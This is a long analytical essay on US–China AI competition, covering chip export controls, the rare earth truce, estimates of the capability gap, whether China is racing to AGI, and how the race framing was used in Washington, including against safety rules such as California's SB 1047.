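AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth rules by two months. On 16 November, with the truce due for renewal, Washington restricted China's use of chips in foreign data centres. The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban would expire on 27 November unless Beijing renewed it.

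China's foreign ministry called the American rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further, promising countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries argued that the rule broke an understanding between Trump and Xi. The warning came days before Xi was to host Trump in Shenzhen, where officials also expected to hold a first dialogue on AI safety (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

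A week later Beijing renewed the suspension until 27 January 2027. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, which would have brought the ban back into force. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) attributes the restraint partly to Xi's desire for calm relations before a 2027 party congress that will decide on his fourth term, and to his hope of settling disputes with Trump in person. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while American agencies worked out what they wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if Washington went further.

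An earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, made the gloomier prediction that American controls and Chinese countermeasures would escalate until a cornered China looked for leverage in places as dangerous as the Taiwan Strait. The rare earth controls of 2025 fit the first part of that prediction. But the truce has lasted for over a year, partly because each side can hurt the other. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. A warning would also be a strangely mild response if Chinese leaders thought that losing rented chips would make them lose a decisive race.

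### What the controls achieved

Americans who support the controls often quote Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In July 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with one doubling due to less efficient training methods and another to less efficient use of data. A chip shortage therefore hurt them more than it would have hurt an American competitor.

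Six months later DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and many investors and commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is a very small sum for such a model, but it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore evidence of skilful engineering and of a gap in the 2022 rule, but poor evidence about rules that took effect after the chips were delivered.

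The opposing view is that the controls created a competitor. Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in the matter, has complained that they forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The sales figures partly support him. The state had wanted companies to buy Chinese chips since 2014, with little success at the top end of the market, and the controls gave companies their own reason to do so. DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA to Huawei's open alternative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei's chip division says that software has become a much smaller obstacle in the last 18 months. The company plans new Ascend chips for 2027 and 2028. Its goal is to make Ascend able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

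Making enough of these chips is harder than designing them. Xu admitted that Huawei could not meet demand even inside China, so it has little to sell abroad. Limited access to foreign chipmaking machines is a likely cause, which would make the controls on machines more effective than the controls on chips. Training models on the chips is also difficult. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's for training. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that another developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. If that is right, the new American rule began to restrict supply within days, or suppliers had already begun to withdraw in anticipation.

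The controls seem to have reduced the compute that Chinese developers have now, but they have also led Chinese buyers to support a domestic industry that may later make the controls useless. Which effect matters more depends on how long the competition lasts. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will accept the growth of that industry to limit China's compute now, but someone who expects the gains to come slowly, as Ding does, has more reason to worry about giving up the Chinese market and the leverage that comes with it.

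### How far behind China is

Three recent comparisons put Chinese models behind American ones, though they measure different things. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, can carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from one test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores. Tom's Hardware reports the other two comparisons, which come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into a single index, and the research organisation Epoch AI.

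| Comparison | Date | American | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint UK–US test of cyberattack skills | July 2026 | Leading models, 76.2% on average | Kimi K3, 32.2% | 44 points |
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 points |
| Epoch AI estimate | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The joint test covers only one skill, and its results are preliminary. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, although the British institute's involvement makes a slanted result less likely. A gap in points on the Artificial Analysis index cannot be converted into a lead in months. Artificial Analysis has also recently changed the index, adding tests on which Chinese models do relatively badly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index in July but had fallen to ninth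 by September as American developers released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A ranking from a single month can therefore make Chinese models look stronger or weaker than they are.

Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful because it can be compared with an older one. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A gap of six or seven months is close to that average, so China has neither caught up nor fallen further behind. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but that projection assumes Chinese developers will lose both access to rented chips and the chance to learn from American models.

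The second of these assumptions concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. If the accusation is right, it would help explain why the gap is so steady, since a developer that learns from the leader's answers can follow closely but will struggle to overtake the leader. The scores would also overstate what Chinese companies could do alone. All of these comparisons leave out models that developers keep private.

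American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, but the estimates are rough. In May 2025 Epoch AI put about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Its data covered only a fraction of all clusters and sorted them by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that served Chinese customers did not count as Chinese. That omission matters because the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling. The November rule threatens China's access to foreign data centres, and American investigators are pursuing the smuggling.

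Spending in the two countries is harder to compare. Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, about 12 times the $9 billion it counted in China. This exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese government pays for much of what private investors fund in America. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would spend 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) on AI equipment and buildings that year, with about 400 billion yuan of it coming from the government.

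Americans still describe China as about to win. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Observers can also mistake one Chinese organisation's ambitions for another's.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Chinese state, Chinese companies and the Chinese army want different things from AI. So a company founder's speech is weak evidence about Xi's policy, and the army's interest in drones is weak evidence that anyone in China is trying to build AGI.

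Most of the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI. AI Plus and the plans before it focus on industry and wide use. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They limit the claim to China's public conduct, and a government with a secret programme would look the same from outside.

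Chinese official documents mention AGI, but the term they use is ambiguous. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the next month. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a system that can both write emails and summarise contracts. When Xi led a Politburo session on AI in 2025, he stressed self-reliance in chips and software and a strong orientation towards practical uses.

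Beijing's handling of Nvidia chips is better evidence of whether it is racing than its choice of words. A government that believed the first state to reach AGI would dominate the rest would want its developers to get as many H200s as possible immediately, and would worry about dependence later. Chinese officials instead made companies ask permission to buy them, which slowed the developers who might reach AGI first. They may have had a longer race in mind, in which a secure supply of weaker chips matters more than a few years of access to better ones. But that is a race for industrial independence, which a government could pursue without believing that AGI is close.

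Several companies do say they want AGI. Liang called it DeepSeek's destination in the same 2024 interview in which he complained about chips. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was now a certainty and that the company was looking beyond it to superintelligence. In early October NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice. Rendall and colleagues cite this report as a counterpoint to their own conclusion.

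These statements probably express real aims, at least at DeepSeek, which began as a research project financed by Liang's hedge fund and had little need to impress investors. Alibaba also has a commercial motive, since promising superintelligence helps it sell cloud computing. American companies make similar statements for the same mix of reasons. Chinese developers often let anyone download their models. This is odd in a race for lasting national dominance, because rivals get the models too, but it makes commercial sense for a company that is behind and wants users.

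Wu's and Liang's ambitions could still lead the government to intervene. If a Chinese company came close to AGI, the government would have to decide whether to support, restrict or take over the work. It already has the means to do any of these through its control of chip imports and its influence over company founders. A company's aims are therefore a reason to watch the government, but not evidence of what the government has decided.

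The army has the clearest motive to race, but in a different race, over military AI. Since 2019 China's official defence policy has held that war is becoming "intelligentised", with AI guiding weapons, sorting intelligence and helping commanders decide faster than the enemy. At the party congress of October 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons. Ding's evidence that the armed forces changed their plans in response to the American Third Offset strategy suggests that this programme began partly as a reaction. The programme fits the definition of an arms race better than anything else in Chinese AI policy.

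However, drone swarms and software for choosing targets do not need AGI, and the army's use of the newest models seems limited. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, puts Chinese AI three to twelve months behind American AI. It judges leading Chinese models good enough to help analyse intelligence and plan operations, but finds that their energy use and slow responses have kept the army from adopting them widely. CNAS wrote the report to warn Americans about Chinese AI, so it had little reason to understate the army's progress.

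A secret military effort to build AGI remains possible. It would need a great many advanced chips, which Chinese companies cannot get enough of. If Katzke and Futerman are right, it would also need data centres large enough for satellites to see.

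## Who promoted the race framing in the United States

Most of the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, yet by 2025 many people in Washington assumed that it was. Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about race rhetoric in 2018. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he and three co-authors trace the race framing from 2017 to 2025 to study how this assumption spread. They argue that the technology industry used the framing to press for policies as different as export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four presented the argument to a wider audience in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy.

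The history falls into three periods:

- From 2017, defence contractors and technology companies cited China's AI plan when they wanted military work or wanted to avoid regulation.
- Under Biden, officials, think tanks and foundations that worried about very advanced AI helped to make denying chips to China the centre of American strategy.
- Under Trump, investors and executives with ties to the White House kept the framing but used it to argue for deregulation and for selling American technology abroad.

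Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors conclude that the race has been overstated, above all the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will gain lasting dominance. They also think the belief could come true if enough people act on it. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the incentive to invoke China is an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

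The history relies heavily on public statements, which it compares with what each speaker stood to gain. This is good evidence of who used the framing and for what purpose, but weaker evidence of influence, because a contract or rule that follows a speech may have other causes. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and RAND, two think tanks that appear in the history, as the article discloses.

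### Early uses, 2017 to 2019

After China's State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggested in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the US–China contest over AI might matter more than the space race had.

In the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Transformer cites The New Yorker for this account. It is the clearest case of an advocate citing a Chinese programme that nobody has shown to exist, although the conclusion about Altman's motive is one official's opinion.

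Other companies soon made similar arguments. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win the Chinese government's favour. He may have changed his position because he had learned more about China, or because presenting China as a rival now helped him more than pursuing it as a market.

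### The Schmidt commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to study what AI meant for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. His deputy was Robert Work, the former defence official who had expected the United States to build autonomous weapons if its adversaries did. Several other members worked for large technology companies.

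The commission's final report, published in March 2021, ran to about 750 pages. Its members thought the United States was not ready for the competition and wrote that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". They recommended:

- more federal money for AI research;
- a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI;
- closer ties between the Pentagon and companies that sell AI;
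- tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

The first three recommendations would bring money or customers to companies like those that employed some of the commissioners. The fourth would reduce American equipment makers' sales, so commercial interest explains it less well.

The commission had more success with controls than with budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose 2.25-fold rather than fivefold, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, joined the Biden administration and worked on the chip controls. Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continued the commission's work.

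AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes this as the moment when the framing went from an occasional talking point to a permanent part of bodies linking government, the armed forces and industry. AI Now is a research group critical of large technology companies, but its point does not depend on that view. A commission can turn an opinion into draft legislation and train the people who will later carry it out.

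*The Bridge Builder* (2022), The Wire China's profile of Schmidt, calls it unclear why he turned so fully to the US–China rivalry, but suggests that China's stated ambitions impressed him. He told the magazine to consider what China had already announced and done, including its publicly declared goal of dominance in AI, quantum computing and robotics.

### Hearings and a newspaper advertisement

Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the US military, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. He also said that the country whose military adopted new technology fastest would win. The spending ratio depends heavily on what is counted. Stanford's AI Index put the United States far ahead of China in private AI investment in 2024.

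Scale AI won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, a data company that also pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either the United States or its adversaries would own AI.

Politicians also promoted the framing in hearings. A Senate committee titled its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", adopting the framing before the testimony began. Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave testified. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) reports that lawmakers expressed concern that the American lead was shrinking fast. Witnesses who wanted help from these senators had good reason to answer in the same terms.

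Wang also appealed to Trump in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Wang attended the inauguration. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page led to a letter about China's progress, with a five-point plan for winning. The language of war was unusual, as most executives spoke of a race.

### Three essays

The most widely read versions of the argument came from people in the industry who wrote as individuals. They differed in what they feared and in what they wanted the government to do.

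Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. He was arguing against safety regulation. In his version, the race makes other risks seem small, because a country that slows down to address them may lose to one that does not.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AGI would be militarily decisive and that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to it and make an enormous effort to catch up. He therefore wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

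Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese state to start racing to AGI, though he did not claim it already was, and he urged Americans to act first. In a security dilemma, such advice can start a race even if the other side is not yet racing, since Chinese officials who read the essay would see an American plan for a decisive lead. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in the build-out he had recommended, but it also suggests that he believed his forecast, because he would lose money if he was wrong.

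Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and credited the idea to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to build superior armed forces, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. This is a plan for primacy, although Amodei justified it by the danger that authoritarian states would get powerful AI first.

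In 2017 he had warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". His critics cite his change of position as evidence of self-interest, because by 2024 he ran a company with Chinese competitors. But Chinese developers had also come much closer to the frontier by then, and someone who thinks a race has already started may reasonably want the more careful side to win.

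### What companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI action plan, so the leading AI companies answered the same question at the same time.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support all of its proposals, including faster construction of data centres, wider government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It described a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that criticises the use of national security arguments against AI rules. The 2030 date comes from China's 2017 plan. OpenAI argued that American developers would fall behind if they had to pay for copyrighted material, because Chinese developers train on whatever they can get. That argument would support compensating authors with public money as much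 as leaving them unpaid.

Anthropic also referred to China's efforts to build powerful AI, but it asked for better tests of whether models endanger national security and for strict controls on chip exports. Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy.

In their submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but this shared framing did little by itself to determine what they recommended. Each company concluded that the government should do what would help its own business or fit its earlier views. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that companies were by then asking the government for energy, land and contracts as well as freedom from rules.

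### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress set up the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, the commission's main recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the commission, also advised Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state under Trump.

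The commission went further than any Chinese document that its critics or supporters have cited. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

In March 2025 Schmidt and Wang, who had helped promote the rivalry, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They warned that treating AI as a Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expected that China might sabotage an American bid for superintelligence.

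The three proposed using that danger as a deterrent. They expected each great power to discourage the others from racing for dominance by threatening to disable their AI projects with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical strikes. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen American industry, including domestic chip manufacturing.

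Wang had taken out his advertisement about the "AI war" only six weeks earlier. A person can want to win a competition and still oppose one dangerous way of competing, so opposing a Manhattan Project did not require giving up the race framing. Schmidt still used that framing in December 2025, when he published an essay titled *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, in which he argued that the United States had to compete on every front.

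### One argument, opposite demands

By 2025 people were using the race with China to support policies that could not all be right.

| Who | What they wanted | How the race supported it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China must not build powerful AI first | Competes with Chinese developers |
| Nvidia | Freer chip sales | America wins by spreading its technology | Sells the chips |
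| OpenAI | Data centres, government use, access to copyrighted data | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Needs all three |
| Scale AI, Palantir | More military spending on AI | The fastest army to adopt AI wins | Hold defence contracts |
| Andreessen | Less regulation | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk | Invests in AI companies |

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree most directly over the export controls, which Nvidia called "misguided". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, sided with Nvidia and defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses the rivalry in a similar way. Its *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly explained export controls are pushing other countries to replace American suppliers, which gives China an opening.

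The two sides mean different things by winning, and much depends on whether AGI is near and decisive. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) finds that the objections to selling chips depend on how close superintelligence is. The race framing does not settle whether AGI is near or decisive, which is one reason people who disagree about AGI can all use it.

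Commercial pressure can explain part of the turn from denying chips to selling them. Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and had begun to look abroad. Several of Trump's officials had worked for or invested in such companies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Michael Kratsios, another adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. These ties gave the companies access, but they wanted different things, so access alone cannot show which of them would get what they wanted.

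### Did fear of AGI produce the 2022 controls?

Paul Triolo, who helped analyse China's 2017 plan, makes the boldest claim about the influence of ideas from the AI community. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces the export controls of October 2022 to two sources. One is "compute governance", the idea that whoever controls chips can control how AI develops. The other is American policymakers' belief that they should exploit "choke points", places in a supply chain where a few companies control something everyone needs.

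According to Triolo, compute governance began with researchers worried about AI safety. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jack Clark and others who wrote a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Clark later helped to found Anthropic. These researchers worried about misuse by anyone. Around 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or, if it reached AGI first, gain a decisive strategic advantage. Former staff of CSET then took this view into the government and shaped Sullivan's thinking.

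The best check on Triolo's account is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It confirms that CSET's director, Jason Matheny, and its scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan all joined the administration. Chhabra became a main architect of the controls. Matheny had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and his colleagues modelled the dangers of an AI race in 2013. So at least one person from the community that warned about such races also helped prepare the strongest American measures against China.

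It also supports part of his claim about motive. Biden's staff believed that America's lead in AI was at stake. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100, and while China still had difficulty making advanced chips itself. Analysts recognised at the time that AI was the target. Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, within three weeks of the rules' release, that they largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. CSIS titled its analysis *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

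The evidence for AGI as the motive is much weaker. The officials' first instructions, given during the transition to the Biden administration, concerned chipmaking machines, and controls were later extended to AI chips. Trump's first administration had already restricted Huawei, blacklisted the chipmaker SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to stop sales of ASML's best machines. McGuire recalled that analysts saw a choke point and that the Trump administration had shown that the law allowed them to use it, a rationale that does not depend on AGI.

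The dates also fit poorly with Triolo's account. Transformer reports that ideas such as imminent AGI and decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington after ChatGPT, which came out after the rule. The reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in 2022 were about weapons, military decisions and surveillance.

In a much-quoted line from January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior staff had been blunt in private about their aim of keeping China from "beating us to the AI punch" (reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The line is the reporters' summary, written more than two years after the first controls, and it concerns AI rather than AGI. It is good evidence that officials gave the rivalry more weight than they admitted in public, but it cannot show what they thought in 2022.

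Triolo also argues that the military justification was mistaken, because the companies developing China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to its armed forces. However, the Defense Department includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu on its list of companies with military ties, though inclusion does not prove that a company's AI serves the military. Triolo also has a professional stake as a partner in a consultancy that advises businesses on China and technology policy.

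Triolo's explanation fits the later controls better. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, he describes how measures that officials had presented as narrow came to cover much of the chip industry. The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the first to restrict the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. (Transformer wrongly places this restriction in 2022.) Weights matter most to a government that fears the theft of a single very powerful system. For October 2022, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that people interested in advanced AI helped design the controls, which were meant to secure a lead in AI that officials thought vital to security. Internal memos from 2021 and 2022 could show whether any of these people also had AGI in mind.

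### Interests, beliefs and the older worry about China

Advocates of the race framing gain from it, but their claims may still be true, so one has to check them against evidence about China. China did announce that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its armed forces are investing in AI. But there is no good evidence for the Chinese AGI project that Altman described in 2017, and the Chinese state does not behave as if AGI would decide everything.

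Commercial interest also does not explain some of the most important decisions. Nvidia and the companies that make chipmaking equipment stood to lose from the 2022 controls and lobbied hard. The Wire China reports that the controls caught Nvidia off guard. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although its sales there nearly tripled. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House refused. Equipment makers did better by cooperating and persuading officials that narrowly targeted rules would be enough, which let them keep much of their Chinese business.

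Many advocates also seem to have been sincere. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises American strategy but accepts that it reflects genuine concerns. Some advocates also played down the threat. In May 2025 Clark, whose company was asking for strict chip controls, said that commentators had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that DeepSeek was not a threat. He added that it might come closer with unlimited compute, which supported his case for controls, but an advocate who only wanted to frighten Congress would probably not have made the first statement.

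The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025) suggests that technology executives adopted the rivalry once they realised how profitable it could be. Their motives are hard to separate because sincere belief and profit would usually have led them to support the same policies, and because winning contracts made it easy to keep believing in the rivalry.

Defence officials were worried about a race before Silicon Valley was, which is the most serious problem for the claim that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that it was in one. The Pentagon's Third Offset strategy came three years before China's 2017 plan, and Work was one of its leading advocates. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven to use AI to analyse drone video. Google worked on Maven, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark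 Esper, was still trying to persuade technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions.

Those officials worried about an opponent with better weapons, sensors and intelligence. The belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest came mainly from people who built AI or invested in it, and from the researchers and foundations around them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge that American actors constructed the race is about this belief. The charge is much stronger for this belief than it would be for military competition in general.

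## How the race argument was used in debates over AI safety rules

In 2023 Andreessen used the rivalry with China to argue against regulating AI for safety. Over the next three years companies, senators and President Trump used the same argument against particular rules. Only the disputes over rules that would otherwise have survived are evidence that competition weakens caution.

### The argument and its assumptions

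The argument is that a safety rule slows American developers while Chinese developers keep going, so China gains ground and Americans end up less safe. If the government required three months of tests before a company could release a frontier model, the argument goes, Chinese developers would use those months to catch up, and a stronger Chinese AI would be more dangerous than an American one that had skipped the tests.

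In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- The lead lasts. Time saved by avoiding rules has to become an advantage that China cannot quickly erase.
- Rules cost a lot of time. If companies can comply with little delay, dropping the rules gains little.
- Being first protects people more than the rule would. The security that comes from having better AI has to outweigh the danger of releasing it with few checks.

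The argument also assumes that China will not slow down. If all four assumptions hold, the argument is sound. A rule that delayed work by a year and prevented little harm could leave a country less safe. Abiri disputes all four assumptions in the case of AI.

### How well the assumptions hold

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a test of mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

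These figures exaggerate the change, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's estimate, which measures the gap in time, has stayed close to seven months since 2023, so the American lead is short but has lasted. A short lead gives less of an advantage than a long one, but a rule that slows American developers can also erase it sooner, so this evidence does not settle the argument.

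A safety rule's effect on the US lead depends on whether it slows development or only release. A rule that took three months out of every year's development would use up a seven-month lead in a little over two years if Chinese developers kept their pace. If the rule only delayed each release by three months, the company could work on its next model in the meantime, so the delays would not add up. The armed forces could also use the model before the public did.

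Abiri's evidence that rules need not cause long delays comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that tested new products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the more than $50 billion a year that American banking rules added to banks' costs after the 2008 financial crisis.

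These cases show that good design can make a rule less burdensome, but the drug example is a problem for Abiri's argument. A 9.9-month review would last longer than the American lead in AI, so anyone proposing an AI rule would have to show that their rule would cause only a short delay.

Abiri's case against the idea that China will not slow down is stronger. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. He cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, although most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks. But these rules mainly cover political content and would not stop the army from using an untested model. Beijing also dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft, apparently to help the industry, so competition may have weakened Chinese rules too.

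On security, Abiri replies that unregulated racing gives adversaries the same dangerous tools. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody controls. Criminals can misuse an American model and spies can steal it, so testing protects Americans whatever China does. American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model that anyone can download. But in July 2026 the best American models were far better at carrying out cyberattacks than the Chinese model Kimi K3, so rules for American developers would cover the models that currently pose the greatest danger of cyberattack.

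### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

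OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He mentioned China once, writing that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". His main argument was that the federal government should make the rules on national security, including those on chemical and biological weapons. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision.

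Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not mention China. He also rejected the view, close to Kwon's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

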